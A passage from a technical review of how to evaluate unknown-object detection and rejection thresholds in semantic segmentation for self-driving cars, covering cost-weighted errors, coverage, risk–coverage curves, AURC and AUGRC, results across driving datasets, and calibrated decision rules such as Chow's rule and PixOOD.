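- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
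- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The car was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo changed both the software and the map on all 672 affected vehicles. In its public notice, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), said only that the system could fail to avoid a pole or similar object, and did not mention that a damage score was involved.

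The filing doesn't explain how Waymo calculates the score or whether the software recognised the object as a pole. But a damage score evidently estimates the harm a collision would do, and here it was far too low. This car could have passed a test that checked only whether the system detected and labelled the pole. Testers should therefore examine the weights the vehicle uses as well as those in their own scores.

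### Who should set the weights

Switching from the altruistic to the egoistic matrix lowers the share of person pixels found on the road from 99.8% to 70.1%, so whoever sets the values in the matrix decides how much risk people outside the car bear for the sake of those inside. Some philosophers object to weighing lives against each other at all. A German government commission on automated driving demanded in 2017 that protecting individuals take precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. If this is read as a rule that the system must never mistake a human for anything else, it is unworkable. The softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so an infinite penalty for overlooking a person would turn every pixel into "person".

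Choosing the most probable class weights every mistake equally, so a developer who never thinks about weights still treats overlooking a pedestrian as no worse than confusing a wall with a fence. Some weights therefore seem unavoidable, though this argument can't establish which ones are fair.

A related objection comes from the debate about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose whom a runaway tram will kill. Critics say real cars will almost never face such a choice. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues answer that this objection doesn't apply to a cost matrix, because the system needs a decision rule before it can label anything.

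They also surveyed the public between June 2019 and November 2020. In 5,045 answers about street scenes from Cityscapes, 520 people rated how much worse each mislabelling was than mistaking a car for a bus, on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000. Each person answered in a randomly assigned role, either as a passenger in the car or as someone else in traffic. On average, passengers rated labelling a human as drivable ground about 55,000 times worse than the reference mistake, and people outside the car rated it about 320,000 times worse. The difference between women and men was even larger, with women averaging about 450,000 and men about 40,000.

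Chan and colleagues then used the average answers as costs for choosing labels. Within 46.5 metres of the car, the network missed 745 people with equal costs, 607 with the outsiders' costs and 534 with the passengers'. (The paper's total of 2,394 people in this zone doesn't match its percentages, which imply about 3,950.) The unequal costs also lowered mIoU from 90% to about 82% and precision for humans by two or three points.

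The outsiders rated overlooking a human as worse than the other group did, yet their ratings led to more humans being overlooked. This happened because only the ratios between ratings affect the result, and the outsiders also gave higher ratings to the opposite mistake, labelling something else as human, which cancelled part of the effect. People setting a row of sliders can't be expected to foresee this, and many participants said they found the task hard. The survey is good evidence that the public rejects weighting all errors equally, but its averages are not ready for use in a car, and Chan and colleagues don't recommend using them.

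The survey didn't cover unknown objects, which may be the hardest case. A harmless plastic bag would share a row of the matrix with a concrete block that could kill someone in a collision. The row can also contain people. Cityscapes puts buggies in a void class, so for a model trained on its 19 classes, the weight on missed unknowns may have to reflect harm to a child in a buggy as well as damage to the car. A weight chosen for lost cargo would be too low.

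For an approval test, the developer shouldn't set the weights alone, and nobody should set them after seeing the results, because changing the relative weight of missed unknowns and false alarms can change which threshold looks best. The test report should include the full weight matrix, the reason for each weight, and the totals under a few other plausible matrices. If the same system scores best under all of them, the exact weights matter much less.

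## Measuring coverage and plotting it against weighted error

Weighted error is only useful alongside coverage, since a system can lower it by marking everything "unknown". Each threshold for marking pixels "unknown" gives one weighted error and one coverage value. A curve through these pairs shows how much coverage a system loses for each reduction in weighted error.

### Which pixels coverage counts

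Testers can calculate coverage over all pixels or only over the pixels of known classes:

coverage of all pixels = pixels that keep a label / all pixels

coverage of known pixels = known-class pixels that keep a label / all known-class pixels

At threshold A, 96,840 of the scene's 100,000 pixels keep a label, so coverage of all pixels is 96.8%. Of the 98,000 known-class pixels, 96,040 keep a label, or 98%. At threshold B, coverage is 78.5% of all pixels and 80% of known-class pixels.

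The two figures are close because the cargo covers only 2% of the scene, but correctly rejecting unknown objects lowers only the coverage of all pixels. A perfect detector would mark the 2,000 cargo pixels and nothing else, which would give 98% coverage of all pixels and 100% coverage of known pixels. On RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects are much larger, a perfect detector would cover only about 86% of all scored pixels. Coverage of known pixels, which always equals 100% minus the false positive rate, is the better measure of what is lost by rejecting pixels. However, a vehicle can compute coverage of all pixels while driving, because the calculation needs no true labels.

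Either figure can hide the loss of a whole class. If threshold A's false alarms included all 900 pedestrian pixels from the earlier example, coverage of known pixels would still be 98%, but coverage of the "person" class would be zero. Something similar happened in Yan and colleagues' laser scans, where the override erased nearly all the cars that one network had labelled.

Location matters as much as class. At threshold B the system marks 10,000 correctly labelled road pixels "unknown", which leaves coverage of the road class at 81% to 83%. Suppose the lane within braking distance takes up 8,000 of the 60,000 road pixels. The false alarms could blank out that lane completely or miss it altogether, and the figure for the road class would be the same. Testers should therefore report coverage for each known class and, separately, for the known-class pixels in the lane ahead. (If they counted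 all pixels in the lane, a correctly flagged crate would lower the result.)

Averages over many frames have the same weakness. An average coverage of 98% over 100 frames could mean that every frame lost 2% of its labels, or that two frames lost all of their labels. The two blank frames are a much bigger problem for a car, especially if they are consecutive, so the report should also give the coverage of the worst frames.

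### The risk–coverage curve

The idea of trading coverage for fewer errors is much older than neural segmentation. Researchers call it selective prediction, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), a paper on models that match images with text, cites work on it from 1957. A selective model has two parts: a predictor *f*, which gives an answer for every input *x*, and a selection function *g*, which is 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs with *g* = 1, and risk is the average loss on those inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes the risk as

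*R*(*f*, *g*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

where *y* is the true answer, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over all inputs. In segmentation, each input is a pixel with its surroundings, and *g* is 1 when the anomaly score is at or below the threshold.

To draw the curve, testers sort the pixels from the lowest anomaly score to the highest, keep the first *k*, and compute the risk for every *k*. Most studies use a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk an error rate. *A Novel Characterization* points out that accuracy alone often fails when classes are unbalanced or the task is at pixel level, and recommends allowing other losses. The cost matrix from the previous section can supply such a loss.

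| Invented scene | No rejection | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage of all pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 78.5% |
| Coverage of known pixels | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Pixels that keep a label | 100,000 | 96,840 | 78,500 |
| Wrong labels among them | 6,900 | 4,720 | 2,060 |
| Plain error per kept pixel | 6.9% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Weighted error per kept pixel | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The weighted error gives a weight of 50 to a missed unknown pixel and 5 to a wrong label on a known one. It omits the weight of 1 for a false alarm because the coverage axis already shows how much the system has rejected, and the risk is averaged only over kept pixels.

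Threshold B cuts the plain error by about 62% and the weighted error by about 85%. Without rejection, missed cargo makes up 29% of the wrong labels but 80% of the weighted error, so a detector that finds cargo looks much more useful on the weighted curve than on the plain one. The next section discusses whether the reduction in error justifies losing a fifth of the known scene.

The curve falls only while the rejected pixels have a higher average error than the ones that stay. Between A and B, the system removes another 18,340 labels, of which 2,660, or 14.5%, are wrong. This is well above the 4.9% error rate at A, so the average error falls. Rejecting pixels at random would leave the curve roughly flat, and rejecting pixels with below-average error would make it rise.

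The best order of rejection also depends on the loss. For example, one pixel might have a 30% chance of being assigned the wrong known class and another a 4% chance of belonging to an unknown object, with no other errors possible. For plain error, the system should reject the pixel with the 30% chance first. For weighted error, it should reject the other pixel first, because 4% of 50 is an expected loss of 2, while 30% of 5 is an expected loss of 1.5. If the probabilities are right, keeping the pixels with the lowest expected loss gives the lowest expected risk at each coverage.

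That condition is hard to meet. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change of ranking on street scenes. The study kept the estimated failure probabilities fixed and reordered the predicted regions to suit log loss, a measure of how well probabilities match outcomes. Across twelve combinations of network and image set, the new order improved log loss in five, worsened it in four and gave inconclusive results in three. A tester should therefore plot the weighted curve for the actual ranking, even if developers designed that ranking to minimise weighted error.

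### Problems with the area under the curve

Papers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). This is the average risk over all coverages, and lower is better. For *N* pixels in order of anomaly score,

AURC = (1/*N*) Σ_k (wrong labels among the first *k* pixels / *k*)

Dividing by *k* heavily weights errors with very low anomaly scores. If a share *u* of the pixels ranks ahead of an error, that error adds about ln(1/*u*)/*N* to the area. An error just behind the most trusted 1% of pixels therefore adds more than six times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking.

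*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this weighting and notes that AURC can get worse when the ranking gets better. Suppose two of ten pixels have wrong labels. Ordered from most to least confident, score X places the errors first and last, and score Y places them fourth and fifth. X ranks correct labels ahead of wrong ones more often, with an ROC area of 50% to Y's 38%. But X has the higher, and therefore worse, AURC, at 0.30 to Y's 0.19.

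The paper's alternative is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalized risk divides the kept errors by all pixels instead of by the kept ones. In the invented scene it is 6.9% without rejection, 4.7% at threshold A and 2.1% at B. In the ten-pixel example the area is 0.11 for X and 0.13 for Y, the same order as the ROC area. This agreement follows from a formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

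Here acc is the share of labels that are correct when none are rejected, and AUROC is the area under the ROC curve for telling correct labels from wrong ones. If the labels stay the same, a higher AUROC always lowers AUGRC. Some researchers now report both areas, as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does for medical images.

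A cost matrix is a more sensible way to penalise dangerous errors than AURC, because it weights errors by harm. AURC penalises all confident errors heavily, and whether that is a fault when testing a car is debatable. A crate with a very low anomaly score stays labelled as road at almost every threshold, and a tester may well want that to count heavily. But AURC gives the same penalty to a wall confidently labelled as a fence.

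Like the ROC area, both areas include settings that nobody would use. If the errors that remain at threshold B are spread evenly through the ranking, about 70% of the scene's AURC comes from coverages below 78.5%. Reporting the risk at a few coverages that the vehicle might use is more informative.

### Misclassification detection accuracy

Another common score combines errors and coverage at a single threshold. It calls a pixel "certain" if the pixel keeps its label and "uncertain" if the system rejects it. Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, define misclassification detection accuracy as

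A_MD = (accurate and certain + inaccurate and uncertain) / all pixels

In the invented scene, every known-class label on the cargo is inaccurate. With threshold A, 92,120 pixels are accurate and certain. Another 2,180 are inaccurate and uncertain, made up of 1,200 cargo pixels and 980 mislabeled known-class pixels.

| Invented scene | No rejection | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
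| Accurate and certain | 93,100 | 92,120 | 76,440 |
| Inaccurate and uncertain | 0 | 2,180 | 4,840 |
| Misclassification detection accuracy | 93.1% | 94.3% | 81.3% |

Threshold B comes last, almost 12 points behind a system that never rejects anything and misses all the cargo, because the score penalises losing a correct label as much as keeping a wrong one. To maximise this score, a system should reject a pixel only when its label is more likely wrong than right. With the invented error weights, rejecting a pixel lowers the expected weighted error once the chance of an unknown object reaches about 2%.

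If most labels are wrong, a system can also score well by rejecting everything. Williams and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on images from several places, including Scotland. On the Scottish images, one method got its best score, 64.9%, at a threshold where 0.0% of pixels were accurate and certain. An ensemble of five networks scored slightly less, 63.4%, although 17.5% of its pixels were accurate and certain. Williams and colleagues' own method scored 78.1%, with 43.1% of pixels accurate and certain. They avoid being misled by the score because they report the share of accurate and certain pixels next to it.

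They defend the equal treatment of both errors for tasks where later steps can filter out mistakes, such as building a map from several views of the same place. For most safety-critical robots they consider a confident mistake worse than needless uncertainty, so they also report the F0.5 score:

F0.5 = 1.25 *a* / (1.25 *a* + *b* + 0.25 *c*)

where *a* is the number of accurate and certain pixels, *b* the number of inaccurate and certain ones, and *c* the number of accurate and uncertain ones. A wrong label that stays therefore counts four times as much as a correct label lost. In the invented scene, though, F0.5 still puts B last, at 93.9%, behind 94.4% without rejection and 95.9% at A. A factor of four isn't nearly enough if the vehicle's safety depends on finding the cargo.

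### Three Cityscapes networks on other roads

Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Once*, plotted mIoU against coverage on 1,000 difficult street images from the WildDash dataset. Their network's mIoU rose sharply when it rejected 40% of the pixels, reaching a level that the other methods matched only after rejecting 70% to 80%. However, they had picked the images that a plain softmax network segmented worst, so the comparison with that network is somewhat unfair.

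In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) turned the curve into a pass-or-fail test. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, one built on the small MobileNet-v2 and the other on the larger ResNet101. The test images came from Cityscapes and three other driving datasets: KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe), A2D2 (south-eastern Germany) and BDD100K (the United States and Israel).

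Their anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a pixel's output is for its predicted class:

1. Collect up to a million correctly labelled training pixels for each class, with at most 10,000 from any one image.
2. For each class *c*, compute the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix *S_c* of the network's 19 output probabilities on those pixels.
3. For a new pixel with outputs *o* and predicted class *c*, compute *d* = √((*o* − μ_c)ᵀ *S_c*⁻¹ (*o* − μ_c)).
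4. Keep the label if *d* is below the threshold.

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pixels hardly varied. But because the score is computed from softmax probabilities, it can't recover information the softmax discarded. The crate and the tarmac in the first section have the same probabilities, so they would also have the same distance.

Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 minus IoU on the pixels that keep a label, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels with a prediction. They assume the network must have a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. If some threshold satisfies both requirements, they treat the test images as close enough to the training data. The table shows each network's IoU and the coverage it can keep at a risk of 15%, both as percentages.

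| Test images | PSPNet: IoU | Coverage | DeepLab, MobileNet: IoU | Coverage | DeepLab, ResNet: IoU | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.48 | 99.19 | 80.05 | 98.18 | 80.95 | 98.67 |
| KITTI-360 training | 74.41 | 94.59 | 71.66 | 62.22 | 76.10 | 98.31 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.81 | 86.19 | 70.92 | 46.36 | 74.73 | 93.48 |
| A2D2 | 59.38 | 0.27 | 52.82 | 0.01 | 68.77 | 42.66 |
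| BDD100K, United States | 46.86 | 0.08 | 47.57 | 0.06 | 57.45 | 0.61 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.07 | 0.16 | 42.01 | 0.01 | 57.31 | 0.07 |

On Cityscapes validation images, PSPNet meets the risk limit while keeping 99.19% of its labels. On the US images from BDD100K, it can keep only 0.08%. Even DeepLab with ResNet101, the best network on BDD100K, reaches 50% coverage there only at a risk of 28.59%. PSPNet labelled far more pixels incorrectly on the US images, and its distance score also became worse at identifying the errors. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.89 on Cityscapes to 0.63 on the US images.

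The ranking of the networks also changed. PSPNet was best on Cityscapes, but the ResNet version of DeepLab was ahead on every other dataset. A team that chose its network by Cityscapes results alone would have picked the wrong one for Karlsruhe, even though that city is close to some of the training cities.

Small differences can decide whether a network passes. The MobileNet version passes on one part of KITTI-360 with 62.22% coverage and fails on the other with 46.36%, although its IoU on the two parts differs by less than one point. On A2D2, the ResNet version fails with 42.66% coverage, but would pass if the permitted risk were raised from 15% to 15.24%. Readers can see such near misses on the full curve, but not from a pass-or-fail result.

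The study's IoU figures match the networks' mIoU, which weights small and large classes equally, so a risk of 15% here doesn't mean that 15% of the kept pixels have the wrong label. *Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that labels 95.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly but has an mIoU of 72.07%. Its risk without rejection is therefore 4.9% as a share of pixels and 27.9% as 1 minus mIoU. Both measures are legitimate, but a limit set for one doesn't apply to results for the other.

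The thresholds are also more favourable than a car's would be. Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, in 60 steps between that image's smallest and largest distances, and averaged the results at each step. They say this is infeasible online and present the results as the method's optimal performance. A car with one fixed threshold could do worse, even on the datasets where the networks passed.

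The study tests domain shift, a difference in place, weather, camera or labelling between the training images and later ones. It doesn't test labelled unknown classes, because all the scored pixels belong to the 19 Cityscapes classes. A network could therefore pass even if it labelled every crate as road. Some of the measured errors may also reflect differences in labelling rather than mistakes about the scene. A2D2 splits certain Cityscapes classes into finer ones, such as cobblestone and ordinary road surface, and Henriksson and colleagues suspect this lowered the scores.

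On several test sets, PSPNet's risk rose as the rejection rule became stricter. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which led the system to reject correct labels before wrong ones. They suggest that developers could make a steadily falling curve a separate requirement. This would be a useful check, since a system with a rising curve becomes less accurate when engineers try to make it more cautious. They also warn that rejecting a label doesn't remove the danger, because the vehicle still has to slow down or otherwise respond to the blank area.

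### Newer results

Cai and colleagues plotted pixel error against coverage on Cityscapes. They compared three ways of ranking the same labels: one minus the highest softmax probability, that value averaged over neighbouring pixels, and a combined score that adds these two to a measure of how much the network's last refinement step changed the pixel's probabilities. The table shows wrong labels per 1,000 kept pixels. Without rejection, about 49 are wrong.

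| Pixels kept | Softmax | Neighbourhood average | Combined score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 26.14 | 26.88 | 26.05 |
| 90% | 13.77 | 14.59 | 13.65 |
| 70% | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Rejecting only 5% of the pixels nearly halves the error rate, and rejecting 10% cuts it by almost three quarters. The choice of score makes little difference by comparison. The softmax score is better for a system that keeps 90% of its labels, but its curve crosses that of the neighbourhood average, which is better for a system that keeps 70%. AURC is slightly lower for the softmax score, so choosing by AURC alone would select the worse score for a system that keeps 70%.

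Much of this improvement may have little to do with safety. The network classifies 97.9% of pixels correctly away from class boundaries but only 73.8% within three pixels of one, so roughly 60% of its errors lie in that narrow band. Rejecting uncertain pixels probably removes many of these boundary errors. That helps little if a car already keeps a safety margin around objects, and the weighted curve would show a smaller benefit if the cost matrix gave boundary errors less weight. Cai and colleagues also leave out pixels of unknown objects, as Henriksson and colleagues do. Laskar and colleagues' ISSU dataset labels both known and unknown objects, so testers could use it to draw the weighted curve that these studies lack.

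When Cai and colleagues applied the same network to ACDC's driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the error rate without rejection rose from 4.9% to 19.7%, and AURC rose about tenfold. Most of this increase comes from the larger number of wrong labels rather than from worse ranking. AUGRC, calculated from their figures, rose about ninefold, and would have risen about sevenfold if the ranking had stayed as good as on Cityscapes.

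Counting regions instead of pixels gives much less flattering results. Kang and colleagues divided each network's output into connected regions of one class and called a region a failure if it didn't overlap the true area of that class at all. They rejected the 10% of regions in each image with the highest estimated chance of failure. Among the regions that remained, these shares were still failures:

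| Network | Cityscapes | ACDC |
|---|---:|---:|
| SegFormer-B0 | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| DeepLabV3 | 24.5% | 56.8% |
| OCRNet | 26.7% | 48.1% |

The rates are this high partly because a speck of a few pixels counts as much as a whole road. However, the count leaves out some of the worst mistakes. If a network labels a crate as road, the crate's pixels merge with the surrounding road region, which counts as a success because it overlaps real road.

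Kang and colleagues also found that a score with a better ROC area can still leave more failures among the regions it keeps. On the Cityscapes images, an adapted version of MetaSeg had an ROC area of 0.842 for DeepLabV3's regions, compared with 0.838 for a simpler predictor. But its failure rate among kept regions was 24.7%, slightly higher than the simpler predictor's 24.5%. This may be partly because the ROC area pools regions from all images, while the failure rate gives each image equal weight.

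*ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026), a study of aerial photographs, gives the clearest reason to draw a separate curve for each class. The study compared networks trained to find shadows in two US cities and tested in a third with networks trained in the test city itself. Averaged over 63 combinations of network, training method and city, AURC for the networks trained elsewhere was 0.136 higher on shadow pixels but only 0.006 higher on the background. Their confidence had fallen for shadows, the class they were supposed to find, but had hardly changed for the background. Road scenes may behave differently, but a small class still has little effect on the error for the whole image. Pedestrians cover less than 1% of the known pixels in the invented scene, so even if the system got every one wrong, the plain error for the whole image would rise by less than one percentage point.

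## Choosing the threshold for deployment

The risk–coverage curve shows the risk and coverage at every threshold, but a vehicle has to use just one. A team can choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, set a limit on one quantity and choose the best threshold within it, or calibrate the threshold so that the limit holds with a statistical guarantee. Each rule requires different knowledge about unknown objects, which often determines which rule a team can use.

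### The lowest expected cost

Chow showed in 1970 that if every rejection carries a fixed penalty, the best strategy is to reject an input when the expected penalty for its best label is higher than the penalty for rejecting it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses this rule and related ones. With the weights used so far, the penalty is 5 for a wrong known-class label and 1 for a false alarm, so Chow's rule rejects a pixel when its label has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Developers don't know the true chance, so they usually use the network's own probabilities.

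Chow's rule assumes that every pixel belongs to some known class. To add unknown classes, let *u* be the probability that a pixel belongs to an unknown object, and let *e* be the chance that its label is wrong if it belongs to a known class. With a weight of 50 for a missed unknown, the expected costs are

keeping the label: (1 − *u*) · 5*e* + *u* · 50

answering "unknown": (1 − *u*) · 1

Dividing both by 1 − *u* gives a test for each pixel. The system should reject the label if

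5*e* + 50 · *u* / (1 − *u*) > 1

If *e* is 5%, the first term is 0.25, and the system should reject once *u* / (1 − *u*) exceeds 0.75/50, or 0.015. That is a *u* of about 1.5%. The less certain the known-class label, the less suspicion it takes:

| Chance that the known-class label is wrong (*e*) | Reject once *u* exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.96% |
| 5% | 1.48% |
| 10% | 0.99% |
| 15% | 0.50% |
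| 20% | 0% |

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that a test of this form is optimal for any weights, provided that missing an unknown object carries a larger penalty than finding it. Their version also allows a penalty for a correct "unknown", which they subtract from the 50. On a road that penalty may well be above zero, since the car still has to brake or steer around the object. If there are no unknown objects, *u* is zero and the test reduces to Chow's rule. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived essentially the same test in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*.

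### Why one score may not be enough

The test needs both *e* and *u* because one can be high when the other is low. Where road meets pavement, the network may split its probability between two labels even though both surfaces are familiar, so *e* is high and *u* is low. For the crate in the first section, the softmax confidence of 96% suggests an *e* of only 4%, but *u* ought to be high. Blum and colleagues found softmax confidence competitive at detecting wrong known-class labels, which is a different task from detecting unknown objects.

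Better training of the softmax wouldn't solve this. Suppose a pixel has a 50% chance of being unknown, 45% of being road and 5% of being a person. The output of a perfect softmax over the known classes depends only on the ratio of 45 to 5, so it gives road 90%. It gives the same 90% to a pixel that certainly belongs to a known class and has a 90% chance of being road and 10% of being a person. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that every fixed cut-off on softmax confidence disagrees with the best rule in some cases, and they note that the raw class scores can fail for the same reason.

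Franc and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a made-up problem in which they know all the probabilities. A quarter of the inputs are unknown and the rest belong to three known classes. The system must accept at least 70% of the known inputs and at most 20% of the unknown ones.

| Score used for rejection | ROC area | Error on accepted known inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best possible separation of unknown from known | 0.88 | 15.7% |
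| Chance of a wrong known-class label | 0.76 | Can't meet the limits |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Mixture tuned to the limits | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The perfect detector of unknown inputs has the highest error of the three scores that meet the limits. A leaderboard sorted by ROC area would rank it equal to the best of the three.

On real images the gain can be tiny. When Franc and colleagues added softmax confidence to a nearest-neighbour anomaly score, using CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the known data, the error on accepted known images fell from 0.665% to 0.652%. Their metric is also somewhat biased towards the mixture, because it reports the result for whichever mixture does best on the evaluation data, including those that give one of the two scores no weight.

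A bad estimate of *u* can make a combined score worse than softmax confidence alone. Narasimhan and colleagues combined softmax confidence with two different anomaly scores on ImageNet photographs and tested against eight sets of unknown images. One combination beat softmax confidence alone on five sets and lost on three, while the other lost on all eight. Both teams worked with whole images, so how much a combined score would help pixel labelling on roads is still unknown.

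The doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) proposes a single measure, KLoS, meant to capture both kinds of uncertainty. This is consistent with the theory, since the left side of the test is also a single number once the weights are fixed. But if the weights or the frequency of unknown objects change, the two parts should count differently, and a score that combines them in a fixed way can't adjust.

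### Estimating the chance of an unknown object

A raw anomaly score can't be used directly as *u*. According to *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), it may be on a different scale from the class scores, so on an unfamiliar object it may grow too slowly to outweigh them. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the unknown data, examples of known classes alone are not enough to learn the best rule reliably.

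Both *SCOD* and Narasimhan and colleagues get around this with an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs. For a car, that could be ordinary driving footage. Narasimhan and colleagues train a second classifier to tell labelled known images from the mixture, which gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input is in the mixture. If a share *m* of the mixture is known, then

*p*_unknown / *p*_known = (*p*_mixture / *p*_known − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

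where each *p* is the density of such inputs in that group. They estimate *m* from images that certainly contain nothing unknown, because there the ratio of mixture to known is simply *m*. In tests with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, this often did worse than methods without any unknown data when the unknown objects in the mixture differed from those in the test. Footage from one country may therefore be of limited use in another.

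*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* estimates the same kind of ratio for every pixel of a street scene. Its method outputs a spread of plausible values rather than a single value, partly because networks easily confuse rare known classes with unknown objects.

### How rarity moves the cheapest threshold

A team with labelled unknown objects can skip these estimates. It counts the errors at every threshold, multiplies them by the weights and takes the cheapest. For the invented scene, with a weight *w* on each missed unknown pixel, the totals are

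threshold A: 800*w* + 19,600 + 1,960 = 800*w* + 21,560

threshold B: 100*w* + 9,800 + 19,600 = 100*w* + 29,400

The two cost the same when 700*w* = 7,840, which gives a *w* of 11.2. With a larger weight B is cheaper, so a weight of 50 favours B comfortably. This is a convenient way to argue about weights, because people who can't agree on whether a missed pixel should cost 30 or 300 may still agree that it should cost more than 11.2. (Running without rejection is dearer than A at any weight, since A removes enough wrong known-class labels to pay for its false alarms.)

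However, cargo makes up 2% of the pixels in this scene, a far larger share than unknown objects would normally occupy in a car's camera images. Suppose unknown pixels are 100 times rarer and the other counts stay the same. B finds only 7 more of them than A, for the same extra penalty of 7,840, so the break-even weight rises to 1,120. At a weight of 50, A is now the better choice, although neither the detector nor the harm of hitting the cargo has changed.

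The test for single pixels shows the same effect. By Bayes' rule,

*u* / (1 − *u*) = π / (1 − π) · *g*

where π is the overall share of unknown pixels, and *g* is how many times more often unknown objects produce such a pixel than known classes do. To reach the limit of 0.015, *g* has to exceed 0.735 if 2% of pixels are unknown. If 0.02% are, it has to exceed 75. In the crowded scene the system should reject pixels that look slightly more known than unknown, and on an ordinary road only those that look very strange indeed.

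A threshold tuned on images full of unknown objects will therefore reject too much in everyday driving, if the team means its weights literally. In principle, the team can correct this by scaling the missed unknowns down to their real frequency before adding up the weighted errors, but few teams will know that frequency even to within a factor of ten. The right weight for a missed unknown may also be very large if the object could be a child in a buggy. A weight as high as those in Chan and colleagues' public survey would still favour B even if cargo were 100 times rarer.

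### A limit on one quantity

When nobody can justify a weight or a frequency, the team can instead limit the share of kept labels that may be wrong. Suppose the limit for the invented system is 5%. Without rejection, 6.9% of the labels are wrong, which exceeds the limit. Setting A meets it, with an error of 4.9% and a coverage of 96.8% of all pixels. Setting B also meets it but covers fewer pixels, so the team picks A. If the limit were 3%, only B would meet it.

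Franc and colleagues also study a rule with two limits. The system must accept at least a given share of known inputs and at most a given share of unknown ones. Among the settings that meet both limits, the rule picks the one with the fewest errors on known inputs. Neither share depends on how common unknown objects are, so the rule is attractive when π is unknown.

Sometimes no threshold meets both limits. Suppose the invented system must keep at least 90% of known pixels and miss at most 10% of unknown ones. A misses 40% of the unknown pixels, and B keeps only 80% of the known ones. If we interpolate linearly between them, a threshold that keeps 90% would still miss about 24%. The team then needs a better detector or weaker limits. The cost rule would not have shown this, because it always selects a threshold, even when all of them are bad.

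Limiting false alarms is the most convenient way to set the threshold, since it requires no unknown objects. A typical threshold rejects 5% of the known data. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* objects that the system then abstains on that 5% regardless of what it contains. If the anomaly score is poor, the rejected data may include inputs that are easy to classify, while unknown inputs are still accepted.

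### PixOOD's calibrated decision

The detector PixOOD has a limit on false alarms built in. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), in *PixOOD*, argue that training with stand-in objects amounts to assuming what anomalies look like. They use only known-class data:

1. A pretrained network, DINOv2, turns each small patch of the image into 1,024 numbers.
2. PixOOD reduces these to two: a class score from a small added network, and the distance to the nearest of several stored examples that represent the class.
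3. It fits a normal distribution to the known training patches in this two-dimensional space. For unknown patches it assumes another normal distribution, a very broad one.
4. For each patch it divides the known density by the unknown density, and it treats the patch as known if this ratio is above a cut-off.
5. The developer states an acceptable false alarm rate, and PixOOD uses the highest cut-off that stays within it.

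Neyman and Pearson showed that no other rule with the same false alarm rate would miss fewer unknown patches, provided the distributions for known and unknown patches are both right. The distribution for unknown patches is a guess, so the rule may not be optimal. The false alarm rate doesn't depend on that guess but on how well a normal distribution fits the known patches, which a tester can check on fresh images.

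Vojíř and colleagues then rescale the ratio into an anomaly score. A threshold of 0.95 on this score would reject 5% of known patches, so an engineer who wants to reject at most 1% raises the threshold to 0.99.

The score doesn't measure how many unknown objects the system will miss. In Laskar and colleagues' test on Indian roads, a 5% limit would have been enough to find 95% of the unknown pixels on the road, but far too strict to find the same share across the whole image. The limit is therefore meaningless unless the team says which pixels it covers.

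### Separate thresholds for each class

At threshold A, a false alarm rate of 2% over all known pixels allowed the system to lose all 900 pedestrian pixels. If the 2% limit applied to each class separately, the system could lose at most 18 of them. PixOOD can be calibrated either way. Vojíř and colleagues recommend calibrating per class when one class, such as road, matters most. When all classes matter, they found that a single calibration worked better. With separate thresholds, the system must first decide which class to test a patch against, and if it picks the wrong one, an ordinary patch can look anomalous.

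*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel et al., 2026) measures this trade-off on microscope images of mouse liver. The known classes are healthy tissue and several common kinds of damage, and the unknown classes are dying cells and flaws in the slides.

| Result on liver images | One threshold | A threshold per class |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known damage wrongly marked "unknown" | 28.08% | 3.64% |
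| Unknown findings labelled as known damage | 0.69% | 10.51% |
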